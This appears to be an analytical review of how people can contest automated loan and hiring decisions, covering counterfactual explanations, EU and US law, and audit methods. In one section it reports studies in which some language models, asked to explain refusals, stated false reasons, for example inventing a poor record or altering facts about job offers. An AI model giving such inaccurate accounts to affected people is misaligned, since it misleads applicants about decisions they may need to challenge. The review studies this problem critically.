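One of the three stronger grounds for challenging a decision is that equally accurate models disagree about the person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for particular people. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve her. If she should be refused, 30 models are wrong, and if she should be approved, 70 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

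That is a good reason to look at her file again, but a weaker reason to reverse the refusal than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The 30% figure applies to a model picked before anyone knows its answer. The lender's model is one of the 70 that refused her, and if refusal was right, its decision was correct. The split shows that the decision was partly luck, which many people would find objectionable in itself, but it does not show which answer is correct.

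Wrong input data is a much simpler ground. Suppose a lender records an applicant's annual income as €24,000 when she earns €42,000, because someone swapped the digits. It refuses her, although its system would have approved anyone in her position who earned at least €30,000. The lender could explain this in several ways, all of them true:

| What the lender writes | What the applicant is likely to conclude |
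|---|---|
| "An income of €30,000 would have been enough." | She earns more than that, so something is wrong |
| "We recorded your income as €24,000. An income of €30,000 would have been enough." | The recorded figure is wrong |
| "An extra €6,000 of income would have been enough." | She needs to earn €48,000 |
| "Card balances of €1,000 would have been enough." | She should pay down her cards |

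The first wording reveals the error only if she compares the figure with her actual income, which most people would do. The second makes the comparison for her, and Wachter and colleagues used this form in their original example. The third hides the mistake, yet Barocas and colleagues use this form ("$5,000 more") as a standard illustration of a counterfactual, as do Huang and Grote. The fourth is about an input the lender recorded correctly, so she has no reason to think about her income.

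If a rejected loan applicant notices that the lender recorded her income wrongly, a payslip and a second run of the system should settle the matter. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if the model is right and her corrected data produce an approval, the refusal was epistemically incorrect. The lender could dispute this only by questioning the model it uses for everyone else.

Overlooked evidence can support a challenge even if the model handled the recorded data perfectly. If a detection program flags a student's essay for cheating, she can produce dated drafts. Marta could show her bank a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that ideal predictions based on more information lead to no more wrong decisions on average than those based on less. The theorem supports considering such evidence, but it doesn't establish how much a job contract should raise Marta's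 estimated probability of repaying. The bank also knows that applicants send only evidence that helps them, so in practice the two sides have to negotiate.

### Which failures counterfactuals reveal

Huang and Grote start with what might have gone wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal it.

A true explanation is most likely to support a challenge when the decision was discriminatory. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" could be enough on its own to demand that an employer reconsider. Other cases require more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would also have needed to show that his illness had lowered the score and had no bearing on the work. He had earlier job reports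 to support this, while another applicant with the same counterfactual explanation might have had none.

There are also many counterfactuals to check. An employer's system might reject a candidate even if she were white, and even if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. With ten attributes that the employer should not use, there are 1,023 combinations to test, even if each attribute has only one alternative value. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can easily leave out the damaging one.

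An attribute can also count against someone without being decisive. Suppose a 45-year-old with Marta's finances would have scored 562 points. The bank requires 580, so it could not truthfully tell Marta that she would have got the loan at 45. But her age still lowered her score by 22 points. She could learn this from a reply that gave the new score, but not from one that said only "still refused".

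A model can also fail when a pattern that holds for most people does not hold for the person in question. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, so the pattern is reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him good grounds to object if he knows enough medicine to see why it matters.

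Counterfactuals are least suited to finding wrong data. In Huang and Grote's mortgage example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has miscalculated or misrecorded her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but such errors are random, so the bank's explanation may not mention the wrong input. The bank could more simply show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

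### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people run several queries of their own on the model. Marta could ask what would have happened if she had had one card fewer, and then if she had been 45. The bank could no longer steer her towards harmless answers, and she could draw on facts about her life that the bank doesn't know.

The number of queries would have to be limited, because someone who can ask enough questions can reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. The limit creates a new difficulty, since people often don't know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache who can't think of anything unusual in her recent habits until a doctor asks the right question. They therefore suggest case workers who know the system, the law and earlier disputes. That would cost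 much more than an automatic letter, and they don't say how much cost is reasonable.

Wachter and colleagues suggested something similar in 2017, a software interface through which individuals or auditors could request counterfactuals. They noted that the organisation would have to keep the model as it was on the day of the decision. Otherwise a person might be testing a different model from the one used in her case.

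Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues for a legal right to make such queries, citing 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among resolved cases, challengers with no access to evidence about the system succeeded in 1 in 11, while those with at least partial access succeeded in 101 of 109.

The contrast is striking, but it is weak evidence of what access would achieve for everyone else. Stewart acknowledges that people with strong cases are more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and presents the figures as a diagnosis rather than as proof of cause and effect. The coding makes this problem worse because, in borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. A well-founded complaint could therefore count as evidence of access. Stewart did all the coding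 alone, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still unresolved.

Six of the eight unsuccessful cases with access concerned online platforms, which Section 230, an American law, shields from liability for what users post. The challengers in those six cases lost despite having full evidence about the algorithm.

### What legal experts found lacking

Applicants may need expert help to use an explanation, so it matters whether lawyers can use one. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

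Participants acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser. An automated system had refused two customers, one of whom it had wrongly classed as high-risk. Every participant saw a SHAP chart of how the system worked in general and two of three kinds of explanation for the individual refusals: a SHAP chart, counterfactuals from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE, one that matched the refusal and one that would have reversed it. The researchers told participants to assume that the bank's explanations were truthful, so the study bears directly on what a true explanation can do.

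Most participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They considered the general SHAP chart inadequate for contesting a decision, and were evenly divided on the individual one. A small majority thought DiCE was suitable for contesting a decision. One participant said that with DiCE "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly", as in the income example. But participants thought DiCE was inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair, and one could not see how it would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination.

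Participants wanted a written text alongside the charts. Two interviewees also asked for a justification of the decision, as Górski does.

Only six people assessed DiCE, so different participants could easily have reversed a small majority. Most were academics from the researchers' own network, and State and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The study is best read as a list of faults that informed readers noticed. If specialists struggled with these charts, most bank customers probably wouldn't manage better, though they would know their own finances.

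### Enough for a review, if not a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that the usual explanations don't give a person enough to contest a decision. Whether they are right depends on what the explanation has to achieve. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that justifies overturning a decision from evidence that justifies reviewing it, and they require only evidence that justifies a review.

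By that standard, the German applicant who was refused a loan of 1,344 but could have borrowed 1,382 has a good case. At least one of the decisions on these nearly identical requests is wrong, and it may be her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues call such evidence very weak because almost every model makes errors somewhere, but her evidence is much more specific than that, and an employee could check her file in a few minutes. They are right about ordinary near misses, because any threshold separates people who are almost identical. An applicant with 579 points has no grounds for complaint merely because the bank accepted someone with 580.

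An explanation can also help a person find stronger evidence. In the income example, the payslip proves the error, but the applicant would not have known to send it without the counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues argued for counterfactuals on this basis in 2017, noting that a person who doesn't know which data mattered might have to check tens of thousands of items. But a counterfactual about the wrong input leads the person to check the wrong data.

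The pessimistic argument also covers only disputes about accuracy. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside ethical objections, including discrimination. A true counterfactual can be strong evidence in such cases. Many people who receive an explanation have no error to find. An applicant who learns that her correctly recorded income was €2,000 too low understands the refusal, can plan for her next application and avoids a pointless dispute.

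### What EU law may already let a person see

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to the stronger kinds of evidence. This is their interpretation rather than settled law, and it is much more convincing for some kinds of evidence than for others.

The case is strongest for input data. A person can ask for her data under Article 15 and have errors in it corrected under Article 16, whether or not a human made the decision. The applicant whose lender recorded €24,000 could therefore find the mistake even if the refusal letter mentioned only her cards. Wachter and colleagues objected in 2017 that organisations did not have to identify which records had influenced a decision, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since changed that for solely automated decisions.

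A right to test other inputs is less certain. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that an explanation can include any information that helps a person understand the decision, so it could include a few queries to the model. But the court in *Dun & Bradstreet* left open which variations in the data an organisation must report, and the main purpose of Huang and Grote's proposal is to let the person choose them.

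The argument is weakest for disagreement between models. It relies on the GDPR's non-binding recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. Even a binding duty to reduce errors would not obviously require a lender to tell each applicant how uncertain her result was. A lender that had trained only one model would also have to train others before it had any disagreement to disclose.

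If the bank overlooked evidence such as Marta's new job contract, she could send it using her right to express her view under Article 22 or the Consumer Credit Directive. Neither provision obliges the bank to change its decision.

Wachter and colleagues point out that if a person wins a review under Article 22 and an employee makes the new decision, the person cannot contest it again under that article, because it is no longer based solely on automated processing. A consumer who is refused a second time would have to rely on the directive, which would apply only if the new assessment still involved automated processing.

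## Do all groups of people get equally good explanations?

A refused customer can compare the bank's letter with her own file, but not with the letters other customers received, so she can't tell whether the bank explains its refusals better to men, younger people or native speakers. Veldanda's phrase "equal-quality disclosure" means explanations that are equally true, clear and useful for all groups of people.

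### What could be equal

A bank could aim for explanations that are equal in wording, faithfulness, comprehension or practical use, and equality in one does not guarantee equality in the others. Suppose Marta's bank sends the same two sentences to four customers with identical finances: "Your card balances of €6,400 are too high. Had they been €1,500, we would have approved the loan." Marta has savings and can pay off the €4,900 difference immediately. Another customer, who learned the language as an adult, thinks a "balance" is money in an account and doesn't understand why having €6,400 is a problem. A blind customer receives the letter as a scanned image that her screen reader cannot read. The last customer understands the letter but has no savings, so the explanation is of little use to him for years.

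Everyone gets the same wording, and the explanation is equally true for all of them, but only Marta benefits much from it. Equal treatment in the fuller sense would require different letters, or at least different formats and some help.

Popoola and Sheppard define fair explanations by a condition that the four letters would satisfy:

P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ · | X_rel = x, A = b)

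E(X) is the explanation, X_rel stands for the facts relevant to the decision, and A is a protected attribute, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Under this condition, two people with the same relevant facts must have the same chance of receiving any particular explanation, whichever group they belong to. Popoola and Sheppard recognise that this isn't enough. They call the equal ability of all groups to understand and act on explanations "epistemic fairness", and report that no existing metric measures it. Research has mostly measured the texts themselves, because software can count words more easily than it can establish what a reader understood.

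### Whether any law requires equality

Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that the article does not mention differences between social groups. The word "clear" still gives some protection. A scanned image is not clear to a blind reader, so a bank that sends her one arguably owes her something better. This sets a minimum for each person, but it would not stop a bank from sending excellent letters to a favoured group and adequate ones to everyone else.

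Veldanda bases the legal case for equality on Article 13 of the AI Act, which is a poor choice because that article concerns providers' duties to deployers.

Other EU laws come closer. The GDPR requires organisations to give people information in an intelligible and easily accessible form. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, requires consumer banking services to be accessible to people with disabilities and to keep the language of their information at or below an upper-intermediate level. It is arguable whether the Act covers a letter refusing a loan, but the blind customer would have a reasonable case that it does.

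EU discrimination law distinguishes between treating someone worse because of a protected attribute and applying a neutral practice that disadvantages a group without good justification. Giving some people worse explanations could count as either, if a court accepted that a worse explanation is a worse service. The main EU-wide directives cover race and sex for services such as loans, but their rules on age, religion and disability concern employment. National laws often go further.

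A promising starting point in American law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The CFPB's official summary of Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, includes the denial of credit among those aspects. A lender that deliberately gave white applicants fuller reasons than Black applicants would find this very hard to defend.

A neutral practice, such as sending every notice only in English, is harder to challenge. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", under which such a practice could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group and the lender had no sufficient business justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 21 July, removed the test. The Bureau reasons that the Act lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has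 relied on in other statutes. Supporters of the test can point to a 1976 Senate report, which left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

Losing the effects test probably matters less for explanations than it appears to. The old regulation applied the test to "a creditor's determination of creditworthiness", and a lender writes its notice after making that determination. An applicant complaining about an English-only notice would therefore have had to argue that the test covered more than the regulation's wording did. Her argument is even weaker now, because the regulation now contradicts its main point.

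The amended Regulation B still prohibits intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of neutral criteria as stand-ins for protected attributes, according to a law firm's summary (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). State laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still cover unintended discriminatory effects. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has had its own rules on discriminatory effects since late 2025, although mortgage lenders are challenging them in court (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over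 the federal change on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

In May 2026 the CFPB dropped the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. This less noticed change may matter more for research, because outsiders could have used those reasons to check whether lenders explain refusals differently to different groups of business owners.

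### Explanation methods that fit some groups worse

Researchers first looked for unequal explanations in the methods that produce the figures. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), Balagopalan and colleagues examined LIME-type explanations in finance, healthcare, university admissions and criminal justice. According to Veldanda, they found that the explanations matched the underlying model substantially more closely for some protected groups than for others.

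This is probably because the simple model behind such an explanation may fit the largest group best. Suppose a bank has 900 customers from one group and 100 from another, and the simple model reproduces 95% of the decisions about the larger group but only 75% of those about the smaller. Its overall accuracy is 93%, which looks good, but the model misdescribes a quarter of the decisions about the smaller group.

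*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai et al., 2022) defines several gaps in explanation quality between groups. An explanation method may match the model less closely for one group, or its explanations may be less stable, so that a trivial change in a person's data produces a different list of reasons. These gaps arise before anyone writes a letter to the person, and a bank that uses a language model to turn the figures into prose adds another step at which quality can differ.

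### Four hundred pairs of names

Veldanda (2026) tested whether language models explain the same decision differently to different people. The study used 80 templates, 20 each from hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk assessment. Each template described a person and stated a decision, and the model only had to explain it. Veldanda changed only the person's name or another sign of group membership, to compare explanations by sex, race, age, religion and combinations of these. Five models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, LLaMA 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B) produced 400 pairs of explanations.

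Veldanda compared each pair on eight metrics, most of them established measures such as word count and reading level. Two were new. The hedging density score measures how tentative an explanation e sounds:

HDS(e) = Σ w_h × count(h, e) / |e|

The formula multiplies the count of each hedging phrase h by its weight w_h, adds the results and divides the sum by the number of words in e. Words like "unclear" have a weight of 3, words like "might" 2 and words like "generally" 1. A 100-word letter with one "unclear", two uses of "might" and one "generally" scores (3 + 4 + 1) / 100 = 0.08.

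For the other new metric, the explanation faithfulness proxy, Veldanda also asked each model to justify the opposite decision about the same person:

EFP = 1 − cos(embed(e_d), embed(e_¬d))

Software turns the two explanations, e_d and e_¬d, into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The cosine of the angle between the vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. The EFP is therefore 0 if the explanation stays the same when the decision is reversed, and it rises as the two explanations diverge.

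The metric measures less than the name "faithfulness proxy" suggests. No scoring system made these decisions, so there were no actual reasons for the explanations to match. A model that invents new reasons for whatever outcome it is given would get a high score. Veldanda does warn that the metric is a rough heuristic and cannot distinguish well-grounded explanations from uniformly generic ones.

| Metric | Mean difference within a pair | Median difference | Cohen's d |
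|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words) | 29.9 | 13.5 | 0.46 |
| Number of distinct reasons | 3.74 | 2.00 | 0.77 |
| Tone (−1 to +1) | 0.364 | 0.078 | 0.68 |
| Hedging density | 0.0096 | 0.0059 | 0.81 |
| Reading level (US school grades) | 2.03 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.59 |
| Share of specialist terms | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness proxy | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.57 |

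Veldanda reports that all eight differences are statistically significant, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². The means are well above the medians because a few pairs differed enormously. The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 but only 12.6 for LLaMA.

### What the statistics can support

These p-values do not show that any group received worse explanations. Veldanda used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the positive ones with the negative ones. This would be a sensible way to test whether women get longer explanations than men, because chance alone would produce about as many positive differences as negative ones. But Veldanda first removed the minus signs by calculating Δ = |m(e_A) − m(e_B)|, where m is the metric and e_A and e_B are the two explanations.

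Suppose a woman's letter is 20 words longer than a man's in one pair and 20 words shorter in the next. The average difference is zero, so neither sex is better off, but the average absolute difference is 20. Since absolute differences cannot be negative, the test gives an extreme result whenever the texts differ at all.

The published figures support this. If all 400 pairs differ, the positive ranks add up to 400 × 401 / 2 = 80,200. The sum expected by chance is half that, with a standard deviation of about 2,314, so the result is 17.3 standard deviations above chance. The p-value is then about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶⁷, no matter how small the differences are or whom they favour. Veldanda's smallest p-value, 2.7 × 10⁻⁶⁷, is the same number after a correction for testing several metrics.

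The effect sizes are no more informative. Cohen's d divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more "large". But if the original differences were pure chance and followed a bell curve around zero, their absolute values would give a d of about 1.3, higher than anything in the table. The "large" effect for hedging is also only roughly one extra hedging word, such as "generally", per hundred words.

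The study needed a comparison within groups. Swapping one name typical of white men for another would show how much a model's wording changes with any new name. Only a larger change when swapping names between groups would suggest that group membership matters.

The set-up may also have caused some of the most extreme differences. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Veldanda capped each output at 512 tokens (word fragments) and deleted the reasoning that Qwen3 can write before its answer. If the reasoning used up most of the limit, the remaining answer would have been very short, whatever the person's name.

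Veldanda reports the size and direction of 25 differences, covering five metrics and five kinds of comparison. Four are significant at the 5% level. Explanations about women were 17.3 words longer than those about men and contained 1.25 more reasons. Explanations about Muslims contained 1.55 fewer reasons than those about Christians and were about half a school grade harder to read. Explanations about racial minorities were 2.2 words shorter than those about white people, but this difference is not significant.

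Chance would produce about one significant result in 25 such tests, so four is a little more than expected. But the two results for women are nearly the same result, since a longer text has room for more reasons. The results for Muslims come from only eight templates, each run through five models. The p-value for their smaller number of reasons is 0.032, which would not be significant after correcting for 25 tests.

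Veldanda also tested two instructions meant to reduce the differences in Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, the models where they were largest. One told the model to ignore personal characteristics, and the other told it to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Of 32 comparisons, six showed a significant improvement. In four of these, differences in the faithfulness proxy fell by 78–95%, possibly only because all the explanations had become equally generic. In the other two, the number of reasons GPT-OSS gave varied somewhat less. Neither instruction significantly reduced differences in length, tone, hedging or reading level.

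Veldanda suggests that the models acquired these inequalities in training, so only retraining could remove them. Random variation explains at least as well why telling the models to be fair failed, because that instruction would not make their wording less sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

Changing a name can noticeably change an explanation even if the facts and the decision stay the same, and some models are much more prone to this than others. This matters to a bank, which should not give one customer three reasons and another with an identical file seven, even if women are as likely as men to get the better explanation. The results for women and Muslims are worth following up, but the study doesn't establish that minorities systematically receive worse explanations.

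### Letters written from SHAP figures

Van den Bulck and colleagues, at the University of Antwerp, gave the language models actual predictions to which their explanations could be faithful. They used four public datasets: German loan applications from the 1970s, a survey of Saudi employees, data on Portuguese school students, and American law students' bar exam results. For each dataset they trained a prediction model without the protected attributes and selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions. They treated each prediction as a decision, such as refusing a loan or rejecting an applicant to law school.

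They calculated SHAP values for each decision and gave a language model the three most important features and the person's profile. The model had to explain the decision to that person in at most 250 words. They used five models for this, namely Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Ministral 14B.

Each model wrote letters under three conditions. The prompt disclosed the person's protected attributes, withheld them, or swapped one for a false value while leaving the rest of the profile unchanged. The prompt always stated that the prediction model had not used these attributes. The three conditions allow five comparisons, here illustrated with sex:

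| Letters compared | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Women's and men's, with sex disclosed | The letters differ, for whatever reason |
| Women's and men's, with sex withheld | Other facts in the profiles cause it |
| The same women's, with sex disclosed and withheld | Mentioning sex in the prompt causes it |
| The same women's, labelled as women and as men | The label itself causes it |
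| Women's labelled as men, and actual men's | Other facts in the profiles cause it, even under the same label |

Van den Bulck and colleagues checked whether each letter correctly stated the features' values, their direction (whether a feature had helped or harmed the person) and their order of importance. They also recorded which facts each letter mentioned, and measured tone as (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words). Another language model extracted the statements from the letters. In a manual check of 100 letters, 94 extractions were fully correct.

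They found 59 significant differences: 19 in faithfulness, 34 in which facts the letters mentioned, and 6 in tone. These include some of the clearest:

| Letters | Measure | Disadvantaged group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Saudi employees | Direction of the main feature correct | Women: 37% | Men: 70% |
| GPT-4o mini, Saudi employees | Direction of the main feature correct | Aged 21–30: 34% | Aged 31 or over: 67% |
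| Ministral 14B, students (health withheld) | Directions correct | Poor health: 56% | Good health: 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, law applicants | Includes a disclaimer about race and sex | Non-white: 38% | White: 12% |
| GPT-4o mini, students | Mentions the student's health | Poor health: 28% | Good health: 2% |
| GPT-4.1, students | Tone | Boys: 0.37 | Girls: 0.44 |

Some of the 59 differences are probably false alarms. Van den Bulck and colleagues corrected for multiple tests only within each small batch of tests. The basic comparison between groups alone involved about 110 batches. About five of these could contain a false finding even if the groups never differed, and nine contained findings. The best-supported differences are those for which the researchers could read the letters and see how the error arose.

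### Why the false statements follow from people's circumstances

GPT-4o mini gave false explanations to Saudi women more often than to men because of differences in their work experience, not because of their gender. In this dataset, having one to five years' experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, evidently on the assumption that more experience is better. About 53% of the women had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men, so this mistake affected women about twice as often.

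The swapped labels confirm this for age, where the pattern was similar. When the researchers labelled young employees as older, the share of letters with the right direction fell only from 34% to 32%. The letters of employees who really were older remained far more accurate.

In most of the errors about direction, the model presented a fact that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal, which sounded plausible but was false. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B did this when nothing in the prompt seemed to justify the decision. For example, their explanations for students who had never failed a class cited a record of past difficulties. GPT-4o mini even changed the facts. Its explanations for employees who had outside job offers stated that they had received few.

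Hiding the protected attributes can't prevent errors unrelated to them, and it sometimes led to more errors. GPT-4o mini changed the facts about job offers in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt disclosed the attributes and in 20 when it did not. The effective remedy was a more accurate model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.6% of directions right and GPT-4.1 got 94.4%, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o mini, and neither of the two better models showed a significant difference in faithfulness between groups. These two models were also the most expensive. A bank that runs a small model on its own computers to protect customers' data may therefore send less accurate letters.

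### Why coverage and tone follow from the label

Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters were accurate, but disclosing race changed what they covered. They told non-white law school applicants about three times as often as white ones that race and sex had played no part in the decision. When the researchers labelled the non-white applicants as white, the share of letters that said this fell from 38% to 10%.

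The disclaimer is true and probably sounds considerate, but it takes up space in a 250-word letter. Non-white applicants' letters included 14.7% of the facts beyond the main three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0% when it did not. The law dataset had only three such facts, so 50 letters contained 22 mentions of them rather than 42, which is a real loss of information but a small one for any single applicant.

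GPT-4o mini's comments about health are more harmful. Nearly half of its health comments about students in poor health presented health as a factor in the outcome, which contradicted the prompt. A student who believed this would worry about the wrong thing, or might suspect discrimination that had not occurred.

The differences in tone are slight. When the researchers labelled girls as boys, the tone score of GPT-4.1's letters fell from 0.44 to 0.36. A letter with 18 positive and 7 negative words scores 0.44, and one with 17 and 8 scores 0.36, so the gap amounts to changing about one in 25 of these words from positive to negative. Nobody has tested whether readers would notice the difference.

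Withholding the protected attributes removed most of these differences. Some differences arising from the rest of the profile remained, but these are not always unfair. For example, models tended to mention a law applicant's grades when they were good, and more women had good grades, so mentioning grades more often in women's letters can accurately reflect their strengths.

The difference between groups remained significant unless the two remedies were combined by using one of the two most accurate models and withholding the attributes. Even then, small differences could easily have gone undetected in samples of 100.

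That combination would not work for Marta, because withholding an attribute is safe only if the scoring system does not use it. Van den Bulck and colleagues used prediction models that ignored the protected attributes, but the system at Marta's bank deducted 22 points for her age. If the bank hides her age from the language model to keep the tone even, the letter will omit one of the main reasons for the refusal.

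The two causes also matter in American law after the change to Regulation B. A false reason already breaches the lender's duty to state its reasons accurately, so a woman who receives one doesn't need the effects test or a comparison with men. If a letter is worse because the prompt disclosed the applicant's race, the applicant can argue that the lender treated her differently because of her race, which is still illegal, although the lender may reply that it didn't intend to. The effects test would have mattered most for accurate, identical letters that some groups cannot use, such as the English-only notice.

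### Which experiment is closer to real applicants

Veldanda's design is suited to testing whether a name alone changes what a model writes. The setup resembles a bank giving a language model an application and a refusal and asking it to supply reasons. But both people in a pair have the same circumstances, so the design cannot show whether some people get worse explanations because of their circumstances. Most of the false statements in the Antwerp study arose from people's circumstances. Names also suggest class and nationality, among other things, so even a clear difference would be hard to interpret.

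Van den Bulck and colleagues started with records of real people, so experience, savings and grades differ between groups as they do in life. They could also check each letter against the SHAP figures and change one attribute at a time. Their study is therefore much better evidence of what real applicants might receive, and an auditor could reuse its three conditions.

The experiment still differs from how a bank writes its actual letters. The loan records are half a century old, and the researchers set the thresholds low to get enough unfavourable cases. They treated a student as likely to fail the final year of school if the predicted risk reached 10%. This helps explain why, for a third of the students, all three main features pointed towards passing and the models had to find something to criticise. A very strict lender might create the same problem, but it would be less common with an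 ordinary threshold. Each model also wrote only one letter per person and condition, from a single prompt template.

The study supports the claim that a small language model can turn accurate figures into letters that are more often false for women or young people. It does not show how many lenders use such models, or that any lender's customers have received such letters. It also tested only how the model put the figures into prose, not the figures themselves, so any gaps of the kind that Balagopalan and colleagues found would add to the differences it measured.

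Neither experiment involved readers, and both used only English, so they cannot show whether the most accurate model would be any better for the customer who misunderstood "balance" or the one who uses a screen reader.

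## Can measurement help audits and conformity assessments tell form from substance?

An auditor can count the words in a thousand refusal letters in seconds. To find out whether the letters are true and whether anyone can use them, she needs the scoring system, the customers' records and readers to test the letters on, and a bank may not want to provide all of these. The AI Act's conformity assessment does not cover the letters, so it cannot serve as such an audit.

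### A test for each purpose

An explanation has to be true whatever its purpose, so an auditor can start by comparing the stated reasons with the system's behaviour. Suppose Marta's letter names only her card balances and her short time at her address. The auditor loads her file into the system as it stood on the day of the refusal, changes one input at a time and notes the new score. Marta might score 557 instead of 540 if she had lived at her address for longer, and 562 if she were 45. In that case, the bank left out her age, which affected her score more than her time at her address did. Some systems penalise combinations of inputs, so the auditor should also change inputs two at a time, which for twenty inputs means testing only 190 pairs.

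Nobody can check every letter this way by hand. If the auditor checks 100 letters chosen at random and finds no false ones, the true share of false letters could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a bank that refuses 50,000 people a year could be giving about 1,500 of them false reasons.

An auditor can test understanding by giving readers a letter, taking it back after a few minutes and asking them to say in their own words why the bank refused the loan. An open question works better than a list of options, which would remind readers of reasons they never took in. The auditor has to know the real main reason before marking the answers, or a reader who correctly repeats a false reason will count as having understood. Sovrano and colleagues note that legal explanations may address a category such as the "average" customer and need not suit each individual. A panel of ordinary borrowers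 is therefore a fair choice for a general test, but it would hide the difficulties of blind customers or people who learned the language late, so these groups need to be tested separately.

To test whether an explanation helps people contest a decision, the auditor can plant an error. She invents an applicant, changes the income in the applicant's file from €42,000 to €24,000, and has the bank's software write a refusal letter from that file. Each volunteer gets the letter along with payslips and bank statements that show the correct income, and the auditor counts how many notice the error. Some people will report an error whatever they read, so she also needs volunteers whose letter matches the documents. If 60% object to the faulty letter and 25% object to the sound one, the letter helps far fewer than 60% of people find the error.

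Counting successful challenges is more realistic, but the figures are easy to misread. Suppose a bank randomly sends 1,000 refused applicants its usual letter and another 1,000 a fuller one. Of those who get the usual letter, 20 challenge the refusal and 6 win, compared with 60 and 24 for the fuller letter. The success rate rises only from 30% to 40%, but the bank corrects four times as many mistakes, so the number of corrected errors per thousand refusals is a better measure. Without a random comparison, a small number of wins could mean that the decisions are accurate, that the letters are useless or that the review desk rejects valid challenges. An independent reviewer would have to re-examine some of the unchallenged refusals to find out which.

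Recourse is easier to check because the auditor can apply the bank's advice to the customer's file, including side effects such as the years of service a person loses by changing jobs, and see whether the system now approves the loan. Tracking customers who reapply gives better evidence, but it takes months or years of records, and the bank may have changed its system in the meantime.

| Purpose | Test | What the auditor needs |
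|---|---|---|
| Truth, which every purpose requires | Change inputs and compare the effects with the stated reasons | Letters, applicants' files, the system as it was on the day |
| Understanding | Readers state the main reason in their own words | Letters, the real reasons, readers |
| Contestation | Readers look for a planted error | Letter-writing software that she can run on altered files, readers |
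| Contestation in practice | Count corrected errors per thousand refusals | Complaint records, an independent reviewer |
| Recourse | Apply the advice to the file, or follow people who reapply | The system, or records over a long period |
| Detection of discrimination by others | An analyst searches many letters for a bias that the auditor planted | A modified copy of the system and the letters it leads to |

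From the letters alone, an auditor can measure only features of the text, such as length, readability and how often the same sentences recur.

### An audit with 400 readers

Suppose the auditor recruits 200 native speakers and 200 people who learned the language as adults. Each person reads a letter the bank sent to a customer from their own group, then states the main reason for the refusal. Among the native speakers, 140 (70%) identify it correctly, compared with 116 (58%) of the later learners, a gap of 12 percentage points.

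Other readers would have produced a slightly different gap. Auditors usually report a 95% interval, calculated so that about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true gap:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of readers. The result is 0.12 ± 0.093, or about 3 to 21 percentage points. The later learners very probably understand the letters less well, but the difference could be small or large.

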